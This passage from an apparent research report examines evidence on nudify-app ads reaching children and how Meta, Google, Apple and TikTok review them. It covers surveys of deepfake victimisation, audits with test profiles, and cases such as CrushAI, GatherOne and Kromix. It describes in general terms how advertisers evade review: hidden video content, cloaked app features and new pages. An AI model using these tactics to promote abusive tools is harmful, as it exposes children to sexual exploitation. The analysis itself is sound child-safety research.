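Data based on users' registered ages miss every child who has registered as an adult. For the ASA's *The 100 Children Report* (2022), the research agency Kantar surveyed 1,000 children aged 11 to 17 across the UK. Their answers implied that at least 11% of their social media accounts carried a date of birth that made them 18 or over. The true share is probably higher. The platforms require users to be at least 13, yet the 11- and 12-year-olds said they had given their real date of birth on 35% of their accounts, which can't be right. After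 correcting for this, the ASA estimated that at least 37% of all the accounts showed a wrong age.

If an advertiser limits a nudify ad to adults and the platform applies that limit perfectly, the ad can still reach at least 110 of every 1,000 accounts held by children like those in the survey. Even if it reaches all 110, the ad library will show that it reached no minors.

Shared devices add a smaller error, because a child who borrows her mother's phone counts as her mother. Only 5% of the children who used social media did so on a shared device, but the share was 12% among 11- and 12-year-olds. The survey left out younger children, who probably borrow phones more often, and it didn't cover games.

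### Test profiles

Researchers who use test profiles don't have to rely on the platform's figures. For its study of games, the ASA used child and adult profiles in the same way, opening each of 14 games once a day for five to ten minutes between February and May 2024. The profiles received ads 5,923 times. Eight different ads objectified women in a way the ASA considered harmful, and seven of them went to child profiles. Two of those seven were for the AI chatbot app, one of them in a flight simulator rated suitable for three-year-olds.

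The seven-out-of-eight result comes from only four advertisers and one ad network, and the ASA warned that eight ads were too few to generalise from. The ASA's figure of 0.14% for the harmful share is also slightly too low, because the ASA divided the number of different harmful ads by the total number of times any ad appeared, and at least one of the eight appeared in two games.

One publisher told the ASA that its game asks players their age at first launch and passes the answer to the ad servers. It conceded that a player who enters 18 or over may get ads not meant for children. Tests that always enter a child's age can therefore miss ads shown to children who claim to be adults.

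The ASA's *Online Supply Pathway of Age-restricted Ads* used the same technique on 55 websites and 20 YouTube channels popular with under-18s. Of 82,657 ads, 345 were for gambling, alcohol or other age-restricted products, and 50 of those went to child profiles. The profiles visited each site several times a day, so they collected far more ads than a child would. The ASA did not judge whether the remaining 99.6% of ads complied with the CAP Code, so they could have included an ad for a nudify app without affecting the results.

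The most useful recent audit, *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026), examined TikTok. It paired accounts registered as 16 or 17 with accounts registered as 20 or 21. The accounts in each pair had the same sex and interest, and all appeared to be in Germany. The researchers ran each account for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025. They dropped one pair because its videos were too hard to classify, and analysed the 7,095 videos shown to the other three.

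The three younger accounts received 28 paid ads among 2,395 videos, or about 1.2%, while the adult accounts received 515 among 4,700, or about 11%. The accounts in each pair differed only in date of birth, so the gap gives a very rough estimate of how registering as 21 changes the share of paid ads a 16-year-old sees. There were only three pairs, and in the one with an interest in beauty, the younger account received more paid ads than the adult one. EU law also restricts how platforms target ads at minors, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

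The younger accounts saw another 223 promotional posts that the creators had not labelled as advertising. TikTok is not paid to show these posts, so this report does not treat them as paid ads, but a teenager may not notice the difference. Solarova and colleagues sorted the ads into beauty, fitness, gaming and "other", and did not count sexual ads or ads for AI apps.

In spring 2025, Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds* tested Instagram's Teen Accounts, which have stricter default settings. Instagram recommended sexual content to all five test accounts. This is a reason to distrust the default settings, but the test covered recommended content, not paid ads.

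### Recording real children's devices

For the second part of its 2022 study, the ASA had tracking software installed on the phones and tablets of 97 children aged 11 to 17, usually for a week each. The software recorded 11,424 ads. Of these, 435 were for alcohol, gambling, cosmetic or weight-loss products, or food high in fat, salt or sugar. That averages about four and a half per child, but 51 children had none recorded.

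The children had registered at least 17% of their accounts on the four monitored platforms as adults and at least 45% as minors, and gave no usable age for the rest. Almost three in ten of the adult-registered accounts received an age-restricted ad, compared with one in ten of the child-registered accounts. The ASA also reports that the adult-registered group received 47% of the age-restricted ads and the child-registered group 29%, which it describes as almost two-thirds more. This understates the difference because there were far fewer adult-registered accounts, which received roughly four times as many of these ads per account. The adult-registered group had only about 35 accounts, so a few heavy users could have produced much of the gap.

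An earlier ASA study, in 2013, had similar results. Ten of the 24 children in it had registered as adults on social media, and all ten received at least one age-restricted ad. None of the children who had given their correct date of birth received one.

According to the ASA's 2023 follow-up to *The 100 Children Report*, the results cast doubt on the view that children are being "bombarded" with age-restricted ads. That may be fair for gambling and alcohol, but the conclusion shouldn't be extended to AI apps, because the 2022 study did not count ads for them and took place before the surge of nudify ads that investigators have since documented. The study's software could not capture ads on TikTok or Snapchat. It also recorded very few ads in games, although the children spent an average of 26 minutes a day playing them. Less than 1% of the recorded ads came from apps other than the four social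 platforms.

The choice of volunteers matters even more for sexual ads. The ASA dropped 18 participants because their browsing suggested that they were adults, a sensible precaution since a parent may have been using the device. But the same check would remove a teenager who visits adult websites, and such teenagers are probably among the most likely to receive ads for nudify apps. A boy who wants to hide his browsing is also unlikely to install tracking software.

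Researchers can avoid the software by asking children what they have seen. A survey can cover every platform and type of phone, but it depends on children remembering an ad, recognising it as one and being willing to admit seeing it. Solarova and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that sponsored posts often look like ordinary ones. A child could therefore mistake a nudify ad for a user's post, or the reverse, so the survey's figure could be too low or too high.

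Of the studies in the table, only the one in games counted any ads for an AI product.

| Study | Who received the ads | What the researchers counted | Result for children |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASA, phones and tablets, 2022 | 97 real children | Age-restricted ads | 435 of 11,424 ads |
| ASA, games, 2024 | Child and adult test profiles | Ads that objectified women | 7 different ads, 2 of them for an AI chatbot |
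| ASA, websites and YouTube, 2024 | Child, adult and neutral test profiles | Age-restricted ads | 50 of 82,657 ads |
| Solarova and colleagues, TikTok, 2025 | 3 accounts registered as minors, 3 as adults | Ads of every kind | 28 paid ads in 2,395 videos |

### The audience of a game or website

A regulator that can't observe who sees an ad can judge it by where it appeared. The CAP Code bars age-restricted ads from any medium where more than 25% of the audience is under 18, or under 16 for some products. For its study of websites, the ASA mostly chose sites where children made up at least 30% of the audience, to make the figures harder for advertisers to dispute.

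The weakness of this test is that it uses the percentage of children in the audience rather than the number. A website with 40,000 children among its 100,000 visitors fails, while a game with a million children among its ten million players passes easily, even though 25 times as many children could see the ad.

The ASA's *Mixed Age Avatar Report* looked at websites and YouTube channels whose audiences were 75% to 90% adult. Even on these mostly adult sites and channels, test profiles resembling children and those resembling adults received broadly similar numbers of gambling ads, according to SBC News' *ASA calls on gambling to improve its targeting performance* (2021).

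The ASA had to judge the likely audience for games largely from their content. A cartoon cat game or a puzzle game very likely has some child players. But the ad network can send different ads to different players of the same game, so even a perfect audience figure would not show which players saw a particular ad.

### Ads and age ratings in the app stores

Children can also come across the ads while looking for an app. In April 2026 the Tech Transparency Project published a study of seven searches in Apple's and Google's app stores. The group used new accounts and tested the top ten results of each search on AI-generated photos of fictional women. It found that 18 of the 46 different apps in Apple's results and 20 of the 49 in Google's could show a clothed woman naked or scantily dressed.

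In three of the Apple searches, the first result was an ad for a nudify app. Two of the Google searches produced a scrolling row of sponsored apps, many of them openly pornographic. Most people who type such terms know what they are looking for, so these ads are less unexpected than one inside a children's game. But one of the terms described an ordinary kind of photo app, and Apple's first result for it was an ad for an app that put a clothed woman's face on a topless body.

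Users had downloaded the nudify apps in the study 483 million times, according to the analytics firm AppMagic. That total is not a count of people who have undressed somebody in a photo, because several of the apps are general photo editors or chatbots, some refused to produce nudity but would put a woman in a bikini, and one person can download several apps. It also does not show how many users were children or how many had seen an ad.

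The group found that 31 of the apps were rated suitable for minors. One sponsored app in Google's store was rated 13 and over and turned a photo of a clothed woman into a video of her removing her top. Apps advertised on Meta also had low age ratings. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* describes a face-swap app rated "E" for everyone, with more than 100,000 downloads, whose ads put an actress's face into a sexual scene. Claims Journal reported that another advertised app was listed as suitable for all ages even though reviewers had complained of illegal images of minors.

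A low age rating is evidence that children could access an app, since a parent who blocks apps rated above a certain age does not block those rated below it. The rating does not show that any child installed the app, just as an 18+ rating would not show that every user was an adult.

The rating may not be a considered judgement of the app. Google told the Tech Transparency Project that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings in its store. The coalition's system relies on developers' answers to a questionnaire. Apple gave a 17+ rating to the chatbot app whose ads reached the ASA's child profile, while Google's store only recommended parental guidance. Ratings can also change quickly. One developer raised its app's rating from 16+ to 18+ after hearing from the Tech Transparency Project.

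The group does not describe any of its accounts as belonging to a child, so the study does not establish whether the stores would show the same ads to a 13-year-old. Repeating the searches from accounts registered to children of different ages would be an easy way to find out.

### Ads aimed at men

Some advertisers are trying to reach men, which is a good reason to doubt that many children see the worst ads. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reports that the advertiser that used the royal child's photo aimed its ad at adult men. The voiceover in other ads promised the AI that men "actually use". Targeting men makes commercial sense because an app that relies on subscriptions earns little from viewers who can't pay.

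But the platform applies the advertiser's instruction largely according to the ages on its accounts. It will exclude a 14-year-old boy who gave his real age and include one who claimed to be 19. In the ASA's panel, 28 of the 97 children had at least one account that listed them as an adult. The Tech Transparency Project gives the targeting settings for only one ad, so the others may have been targeted differently.

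On Facebook and Instagram, the typical child who sees a nudify ad is probably a teenage boy with an adult account. This may be different in games, where the ASA's female child profile received both of the chatbot ads, including one featuring virtual boyfriends.

### What seeing the ads does to a child

The evidence on this is thin. None of these studies asked children how a sexualised AI ad had affected them. The ASA cites surveys of sexist material, but they hardly cover ads. In one, by Ofcom, 60% of people who had come across content demeaning women online said it really bothered or offended them. In another, by Girlguiding, girls and young women reported that sexism made them feel less safe and less confident. Neither survey isolates the effect of seeing a single image.

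Solarova and colleagues review studies of ordinary advertising in which young people often understand that an ad is meant to sell them something but not that it is meant to change their attitudes. Other studies link targeted beauty advertising to poor body image among teenage girls. By analogy, an ad that presents undressing a classmate as a bit of fun could change a 13-year-old's idea of what is normal, even if he never installs the app. This is plausible, but nobody can infer the size of the effect from studies of food or make-up ads.

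Researchers can't ethically show children these ads to measure their reactions, but they could interview teenagers whose devices had already recorded one and compare them with similar teenagers who had not seen any. The panel would have to be much larger than the ASA's 97 children because the ads appear to be rare. The ASA's test profiles in games received ads nearly 6,000 times, and only two of the harmful ads they received were for an AI app.

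## Tracing harm to children back to the advertised tools

To blame a nudify ad for harm done with the tool it promotes, an investigator has to show that the ad brought a user to the tool, that the user used it to make an image of a child, and that the image harmed the child. The investigator also has to consider whether the user would have found a similar tool without the ad, in which case the ad made no difference to the child.

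The evidence often does not link the harm to an ad. In October 2023, for example, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey used a nudify app to make explicit images of more than 30 girls at the school, with faces taken from social media. The girls described how humiliating it was to keep attending classes with the boys. This account comes from *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a report by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's use of media. The report does not explain how the boys found the app.

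Researchers have asked thousands of children about such images, but the most direct data on how young people find the tools come from 24 of them.

### How many children say it has happened to them

According to UNICEF's *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026), at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images manipulated into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. UNICEF and its partners surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country and scaled the answers up to the national populations. The rate in the worst-affected countries was 1 in 25, so no more than about 440 of the roughly 11,000 children surveyed can have reported such an image. The 1.2 million is therefore an estimate, although UNICEF writes that these children "disclosed" the manipulation. The sampling is a strength because the household surveys were designed to represent each country.

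Thorn, an American charity that fights child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the United States in autumn 2024. It asked whether, to the best of their knowledge, anyone had ever used technology "to create deepfake nudes of you". In Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), 6% answered yes, and the rate was the same among the 724 participants under 18.

*Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) reports far higher rates. Chad Steel, a digital forensics researcher at George Mason University, surveyed 557 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in January 2025. He found that 308 (55.3%) had used a nudify app to make at least one image, and 202 (36.3%) said someone had made an image of them without their consent. Steel's detailed results show that the 55.3% figure refers to teenagers who made images of themselves,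 so it does not measure how many have made such images of classmates. Claims Journal describes the same group as having made images of themselves or others.

Common Sense Media surveyed 1,314 American teenagers in the same age range in November and December 2025 and found that 8% had made some kind of AI-generated sexual content. Of the 44% who had seen such content, 11% had seen some that depicted them, or about 5% of all the teenagers. Some of that 5% may have made the content themselves.

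The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), an American civil rights group, surveyed 1,316 students and found that 15% knew of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school in the 2023–24 school year. In the group's newest survey, *Hand in Hand*, the figure was 12% of high school students, as Common Sense Media reports. That survey covered about 1,000 students, according to WBHM's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship*. With samples this size, chance could account for much of the fall.

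| Survey | Who answered | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNICEF, published 2026 | About 11,000 internet users aged 12–17 in 11 countries | Someone made a sexual deepfake of them in the past year | Up to 4% in some countries |
| Thorn, 2024 | 1,200 Americans aged 13–20 | Someone had ever made a deepfake nude of them | 6% |
| Steel, 2025 | 557 Americans aged 13–17 | Someone had made a naked AI image of them without consent | 36.3% |
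| Steel, 2025 | The same 557 | They had made a nudified image of themselves | 55.3% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | 1,314 Americans aged 13–17 | They had seen AI-made sexual content of themselves | About 5% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | The same 1,314 | They had made AI sexual content of any kind | 8% |
| Center for Democracy & Technology, 2024 | 1,316 students | They had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone at their school | 15% |
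| Center for Democracy & Technology, 2025 | About 1,000 high school students | The same | 12% |

### Why the rates are so far apart

Many more students hear about a deepfake than appear in one. If a boy makes an image of one girl in a school of 1,000 and 150 students hear about it, 15% of the school knows of a deepfake, but only 0.1% has been a victim. The Center for Democracy & Technology's figures are therefore useful for judging how many schools face the problem, but they can't be compared with Thorn's.

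The surveys also cover different periods, since UNICEF asked about a single year and Thorn asked whether it had ever happened. Thorn's rate should therefore be higher even if children in both surveys faced the same risk.

In Steel's survey of American teenagers aged 13 to 17, 55% had made a nudified image of themselves. Common Sense Media surveyed the same age group and found that only 8% had made any AI-generated sexual content. It used a broader definition than Steel, counting images of people in revealing clothes and of invented characters as well as naked images. It also ran its survey ten months later, when the tools were at least as easy to get. Both differences should have raised its figure, so they don't explain the gap.

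The explanation is probably who took part and how they answered. Steel's team showed the full questionnaire to 9,098 parents, and 967 agreed to let their child answer it. Steel acknowledges that these families may differ from the rest. Of the 936 young people who then agreed to take part, 264 were outside the age range. Steel excluded them, but having so many suggests the panel company had a poor idea of who was answering.

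The answer options could also have inflated the results. Participants chose from five answers, from never to regularly, and four of the five counted as a yes. A participant who clicked at random would usually have counted as both a maker and a victim. If a quarter of the sample had done this, they would have contributed 20 percentage points to each rate. The share who clicked at random was probably smaller, because the survey had an attention check and the panel company removed people who answered too fast or in obvious patterns.

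Earlier research on sexting gives another reason to doubt Steel's survey, in which 44% had shared a nudified image of themselves. Steel cites a meta-analysis in which about 15% of young people had made or sent sexual images of themselves, and Thorn found that 13% of teenagers had shared one. It is hard to believe that three times as many teenagers share fake nudes of themselves as share real ones.

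Steel regards his victim rates as a lower bound because he did not ask about images made by adults. They would be a lower bound if the participants were typical and answered accurately, but both assumptions are doubtful. A more credible estimate is that around 5% of American teenagers know that someone has made such an image of them.

Even 5% is uncertain, since a few false answers can distort a low rate. If the true rate were 4% and 2% of the other participants said yes by mistake or as a joke, the survey would report almost 6%. Thorn found a rate of 10% among boys aged 13 and 14 and 4% among girls the same age, which is odd because most of the makers in its survey had targeted females. Thorn says the boys' figure needs further investigation. On the other hand, 27% of the makers said they had never shown the image to anyone, so some victims don't know they are victims.

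Hotlines count reports or images rather than children. Steel cites a 2020 estimate by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, that 44% of the CSAM shared online was self-produced. The figure predates most of today's nudify apps and did not separate AI-made images from others, so it can't measure the harm these apps do. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026), a study of the online communities behind these images, reports that NCMEC received over 30,000 reports in 2025 of users trying to generate CSAM. It also reports incidents at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, with at least 600 identified victims. If UNICEF's estimate is roughly right, only a tiny share of cases becomes public.

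A victim usually can't know which app made the image, let alone how the person who used the app found it, so even a perfect survey of victims couldn't show what role ads played.

### What the images do to the victims

Victims report anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts, according to research by the Children's Commissioner for England that Common Sense Media cites. They also withdraw from social media, feel powerless and fear in public that people around them may have seen the images, according to Steel's review of earlier studies. These are victims' own accounts, so they are better evidence of which harms occur than of how common each is or how long it lasts. To measure frequency and duration, researchers would have to follow victims over time and compare them with similar children.

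A school's response can add to the harm victims suffer. In autumn 2025, after AI-made nude images spread through a Louisiana middle school, the school expelled one of the victims for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making them. The authorities charged two boys only after the expulsion, according to PBS's *AP report* (2026). Students and teachers surveyed for the Center for Democracy & Technology's *In Deep Trouble* (2024) said that schools offer victims little counselling or help removing images.

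Thorn compared how 82 victims responded with how other young people thought they would respond. Of the non-victims, 62% expected to tell a parent or another trusted relative and 53% expected to go to the police. Only 34% of the victims told a relative and 21% went to the police. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a study relying on police records would miss most cases.

The tools also affect children who have never been in such an image. Two-thirds of the teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey were at least somewhat worried about appearing in one without their consent. Of those who were worried, 23% posted pictures of themselves less often and 9% had deleted social media accounts. Ads could add to this fear, since many advertise how easily anyone can undress a person in a photo, but it could just as easily have come from the news or an incident at school.

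### Whether the ads bring in users

404 Media reported in January 2025 that 90% of the traffic to three CrushAI domains came from Facebook or Instagram, which would be roughly 216,000 visitors. This looks like the best evidence that ads bring people to these tools. The estimate does not separate ads from other links, and a reader had told 404 Media that CrushAI was also promoting itself on Facebook Marketplace. But the app had run thousands of ads on Meta, so most of the visitors probably came from ads.

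The choice of domains is a more serious problem. CrushAI bought ads for new web addresses that redirected people to its service. Most visitors to such an address will come from the ads, because few people would have any other reason to know it. The figure excludes regular customers who went straight to the main site, so the share of all CrushAI users who arrived through an ad could have been well below 90%. It also does not measure how old the visitors were, how many uploaded a photo, or whether any of the photos showed a child.

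Download counts are also hard to trace to the ads. Claims Journal reports that a handful of the apps in the Tech Transparency Project's GatherOne investigation had more than 2.5 million downloads worldwide, but that it is unclear how many came from the ads.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, traced 444 connected apps and matched them to more than 84,000 ads on Meta's platforms, according to a November 2026 U.S. Senate letter to Meta. Meta put the number at about 3,000. Some of the apps hid their sexual deepfake features from people who opened them directly but showed them to people who arrived from a Facebook or Instagram ad. Somebody who found the same app by browsing a store might have seen only a harmless photo editor.

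Of these researchers, only Thorn has asked young people who made deepfake nudes how they found their tools. In its survey, 24 people aged 13 to 20 admitted making a deepfake nude of someone else. Of these, 71% had learned about the tool on social media, 53% through a search engine and 25% from a link someone sent them (they could choose more than one answer). Most (70%) had downloaded the app from an app store.

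These figures are consistent with ads playing a large role, but they don't establish it, because "social media" covers paid ads, friends' posts and strangers' videos. Even if the 24 people had been a random sample of makers, the 71% would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Only about nine of them (36%) had made an image of a minor. Some had used general image editors such as Photoshop, which people can discover without seeing a nudify ad.

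Some teenagers come across AI-made sexual content in ads. Of the 466 teenagers who told Common Sense Media they had seen such content by accident, 28% said they had found it in online advertisements, which is about one in ten of all the teenagers surveyed. They could choose more than one answer, and 37% chose mobile games, which covered both pop-up ads and the games themselves. This is more direct evidence of exposure than the ASA's test profiles could give. However, the question was about the content and not the product advertised, so the answers could include ads for pornography sites as well as nudify apps.

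### Reaching the tools without an ad

Steel doubts that removing the ads would achieve much. He told Bloomberg, in the article carried by Claims Journal, that many teenagers already know how to reach these services through messaging apps or the services' websites, so action by social media companies and app stores may have limited impact. This is his expert opinion rather than a finding, because his survey covered what teenagers and their peers did with the tools, not how they had found them.

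There is good evidence of other routes. Medeiros and colleagues collected 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities for adult AI content between June and November 2025, and found links to 54 commercial nudify apps. Much of the activity was promotion through ordinary posts rather than paid ads. On the forum 4chan, the researchers found users sharing free models and teaching newcomers to make the images on their own computers. They linked these teachers to 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer began making images. Somebody who learns this way may never need a commercial app.

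People can also reach these tools through search engines. *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* (Cole, 2025) describes a study of 31 websites offering such tools by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a group that researches extremism. The sites had 21 million visits between them, and the study found that simple searches on Google and Bing led to them. Indicator found that the most popular services also often rely on referrals from adult websites.

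None of this shows how teenagers find the tools. Medeiros and colleagues chose communities already devoted to sexual AI content, and most 4chan users are anonymous. A 14-year-old who has never visited such a forum may still see an ad on Instagram.

Steel's argument also depends on how the teenagers learned about the tools. If a boy sees an ad, tries the app and sends the link to five classmates, all five can open the website directly. In a survey of how the six users reached the site, only one would be counted as coming from an ad, but without the ad, perhaps none of them would have used it.

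Developers presumably keep buying ads because the ads bring in customers, but an ad can be profitable just by taking customers from a rival app. A girl whose photo is turned into a sexual image is harmed whichever app a boy uses to do it. The ads' effect on children therefore depends on whether they lead new people to make such images or only move existing users between apps.

Whether an ad makes a difference probably depends on the user. A man determined to make sexual images of a child he knows will find a tool, and Steel's point applies fully to him. The young people in Thorn's survey who had made sexual images often had more casual motives. A 15-year-old boy said he was curious, and an 18-year-old woman said somebody had dared her. People like these may never go looking for a tool, so an ad is more likely to make a difference to them. But this is a guess that nobody has tested.

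### What a causal study would need

Any estimate of the harm caused by CrushAI's ads depends heavily on the missing numbers. If 5% of the 216,000 visitors from Meta made an image, 10% of those people made one of a child, and half of that smaller group would have found another tool without an ad, the ads would be responsible for 540 people making sexual images of children. If the figures were instead 1%, 2% and 90%, the ads would be responsible for about four people doing so. The public evidence doesn't rule out either result.

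The third figure is the hardest to find because it concerns what people would have done if they had not seen the ad. Researchers can't ethically test this by showing nudify ads to a random group of people. But if a platform removed the ads in one country several months before it removed them in a similar one, researchers could compare how the use of nudify apps changed in the two places.

A study of the effect of removing ads would have to measure the use of all the main tools, including those on messaging apps, because a fall in visits to the advertised app might only mean that its users had moved elsewhere. The removal would also have to be thorough. Meta's removal of the ads for three CrushAI domains would have been a poor test because the app was still advertising a fourth.

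Measuring the harm from the ads would take a very large survey. Suppose that 4% of children become victims each year and that removing the ads would prevent one case in ten. Researchers would need to survey about 36,000 children in a country with the ads and as many in a country without them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. UNICEF's survey had about 11,000 children across 11 countries.

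A survey of makers could be smaller but would still be far larger than Thorn's, which found 24 makers among 1,200 people. At that rate, finding 400 would take about 20,000 people. The researchers should ask makers how they first heard of such tools and how they reached the one they used. The answer choices should list paid ads separately from ordinary posts, though makers may not remember or may not have noticed the difference.

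Companies probably already hold better data. Meta can record which accounts clicked on an ad. The apps that AI Forensics examined show different features to users who arrive from an ad, so their developers must be able to tell which users these are and could count how many of them made an image. Only the police or another body with legal authority could then check whether the images showed children.

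The easiest way to start would be to examine individual cases. When a school or the police identify a boy who has used an app to make a sexual image of a real child, they can ask how he first heard of the app and, where the law allows, check his phone for the link he followed. A few dozen cases could establish whether ads lead to such images, and roughly how often among boys who get caught, though not what the boys would have done without the ads. Nearly 90 schools have reported incidents since 2023, so investigators have had many opportunities to ask.

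## Stopping the ads in the platform's own review

A platform can reject an ad without knowing how many children it would harm. Meta already bans ads for nudify apps, so it only has to recognise them during ad review. It often fails to do so, sometimes because the advertiser has hidden what it is selling and sometimes for no obvious reason.

### What ad review checks

Software usually examines an ad first. It compares the ad's pictures, video and text with those of ads the platform has already removed, and scores unfamiliar ads by how closely they resemble banned ones. The platform decides what score is high enough to block an ad or send it to a human reviewer.

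Banned ads are a small share of all ads, so most of the ads that even accurate software flags are harmless. Suppose a platform receives a million new ads a day, of which 1,000 promote nudify apps, and its software catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will catch 950 nudify ads and flag 9,990 harmless ones. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each, the platform needs about 46 people working eight-hour days. The platform can save money by flagging fewer ads, but then more nudify ads get through. It can also let flagged ads run until someone has reviewed them. Reuters found that Meta had made this concession to its Chinese resellers.

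People are better than software at recognising an implied promise, but a reviewer who sees only the ad can't tell what a "photo editor" really does. So the platform also has to check the destination, which may be a website or an app store page. The news site Context found that four apps with deepfake porn tools had advertised on Meta's platforms. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told the site that Apple would have to verify an app's functions and not rely on "a superficial reading of the description". Ad platforms face the same problem when an ad leads to a store page.

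The platform can also verify the advertiser's identity and look for other accounts with the same owner, for example by comparing payment details and web addresses. Without these checks, a determined advertiser can easily return after losing an ad. 404 Media found that when Meta removed CrushAI's pages, the operator made new ones with AI-generated profile pictures of ordinary-looking people.

### What the platforms' rules ban

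Meta bans ads for nudify apps even if the ad itself contains no nudity. Separate rules prohibit sexually suggestive ads and ads for apps that make fake videos of people kissing. Google changed its advertising rules in May 2024 to ban ads for services that create sexual deepfakes, and its app store has its own rule against non-consensual sexual content. TikTok evidently treats such ads as violations too, since it removed the ones Copyleaks found (O'Reilly, 2026, *TikTok ran ads for AI apps that let users undress strangers*).

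The rules are consistent on the obvious cases, but a platform still has to decide which apps count as nudify apps. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* describes a working paper by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, who tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand. They could make non-consensual sexual images with 109. Another 16 blocked some attempts, and the remaining 30 presumably blocked them all.

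Ads for many of the 109 apps would look innocent, since the typical app is presented as a way to make your friends laugh. A rule based on what the ad promises would therefore allow them, while a rule based on what the app can do would exclude them but might also exclude general image editors that a few people misuse. Meta bans the promotion of "nudify apps or similar services", but that wording leaves unclear which of the two rules applies.

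### Meta's measures of June 2025

Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* announced new software to recognise nudify ads that contain no nudity, and matching technology to find copies of ads Meta had already removed. Outside experts helped the company expand the list of words, phrases and emojis that its systems look for. Meta's investigators had broken up four networks of accounts since the start of the year.

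More than half of the 11,336 ads in Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* promoted domains or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta, even though matching should work best against advertisers the company knows.

Meta also began sharing the web addresses of nudify apps and sites through Lantern, a programme in which technology companies exchange warnings about threats to children. It shared more than 3,800 addresses between the end of March and the June announcement. Companies that receive an address still have to investigate it, and Meta acknowledges that some operators quickly replace the domains it blocks. The addresses can still help app stores, however. In November 2026, Apple removed 19 apps after Wired gave it domains connected to them.

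As its third measure, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the company behind CrushAI, in Hong Kong to stop it from advertising the app on Meta's platforms. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta sues Joy Timeline HK over alleged abuse of ad rules*, Meta counted more than 87,000 ads that broke its rules in the complaint. That is over ten times the 8,010 that Mantzarlis had found, although the two counts cover different periods. The Next Web's *Facebook and Instagram ran nudify-app ads from a single Chinese firm* (2026) reports that the ads ran on at least 135 Facebook pages and that Meta had been acting against the advertiser since 2023.

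The Next Web's article appeared more than a year after Meta sued and reports no outcome. Even if Meta won, the ruling would bind only Joy Timeline and perhaps those acting for it. Other developers could keep advertising, and the people behind CrushAI could try again through a new company.

Meta's best evidence that its review works is the number of ads it stops. Meta says it removed more than 340,000 nudify ads between November and January, according to iGeeksBlog's *Apple pulls an AI “nudify” app after Meta ran ads for it*. That is about 3,700 a day, while Indicator's January 2026 audit, which covered 4 December to 21 January, found about 90 a day. The total alone doesn't show whether Meta rejected any of these ads before anyone saw them. If it includes such ads, Meta's review may be catching the great majority. If all 340,000 ran first, outside investigators are finding only a small fraction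 of the nudify ads on Meta.

### Thousands of ads through one reseller

The Next Web's July 2026 article opens by attributing "tens of thousands of ads" to the reseller GatherOne. This refers to the Tech Transparency Project's count of 30,800 ads for AI apps of all kinds, which ran on 210 Facebook pages. Only about 7,600 of those ads, on 43 of the pages, were for apps that the group had confirmed could nudify.

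Meta had removed ads from 179 of the 210 pages for breaking its rules on sexual content, but at least two dozen pages kept advertising afterwards. On one of these pages, the Tech Transparency Project found an ad for an AI companion app that Meta had removed under its policy on child sexual exploitation. The ad ran from 19 January to 1 February 2026, and the page then ran another 340 ads.

Some of the pages would have failed even a brief identity check. One page that advertised sexual chatbots described itself as a tempura restaurant and had no profile photo or contact information.

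GatherOne's name in the payer field does not prove that its staff saw the ads, and Meta's system has accepted false names from other advertisers. But GatherOne told Bloomberg it had permanently ended advertising access for the company behind one of the apps, which suggests that at least this company was really its client. It also said it complied with Meta's policies and did not tolerate non-consensual explicit material. It promised to suspend new accounts for nudify and face-swap services, but this does not remove clients who already have accounts.

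Other Chinese partners besides GatherOne have this problem. The Tech Transparency Project found that Meta's partners in China had placed several of the ads containing CSAM, and that one of these partners was state-controlled.

A Meta spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company can cancel ads, fine advertisers and close their accounts. But in January 2026, GatherOne received four performance awards at a Meta event in Hong Kong. The internal documents obtained by Reuters suggest a motive for leniency. They attributed about 19% of Meta's revenue from China to banned content of all kinds and, according to Indicator, showed that the company was reluctant to adopt fixes that might hurt its revenue. Meta disputed the accuracy of the Reuters report, according to Claims Journal.

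### Kromix

In August 2026 Wired found that Meta was running ads for Kromix, a nudify app in Apple's store, including one with a deepfake of an American politician. iGeeksBlog reports that most of the video ads hid their explicit content at the start. Meta said that it knew the trick and blocked many ads that used it, but that "no system is perfect". A reviewer who watched a whole video would have seen the explicit content, so the most likely explanation is that nobody watched the videos in full and the software checked too little of them.

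The Facebook page that ran the ads was created on 3 August and had no followers. iGeeksBlog thinks this should have made Meta suspicious. Many honest businesses also start with no followers, so a page like this is a good reason to review its ads more closely but not enough to reject them.

Apple told Wired that Kromix appeared to have added the prohibited features after passing Apple's review. The OECD's *Meta and Apple Fail to Block AI Deepfake App*, an AI-written summary, says the ads and the app came down only after journalists asked about them.

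### Apps that change for people who come from an ad

Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at AI Forensics, examined an app in Google's store that offered hairstyles and outfits. People who installed it directly from the store saw those features, but people who arrived from a Meta ad could see a different interface that made sexual images. The source is 林 (2026), *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*, a Taiwanese news report on the AI Forensics study.

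Other apps in the network posed as pet portrait makers, language tutors and workout coaches. When someone opened one, it contacted a server that decided which version to show. Gangwar (2026) explains in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that the researchers did not work out every condition behind that decision. People who had not clicked an ad may therefore also have been able to reach the sexual features.

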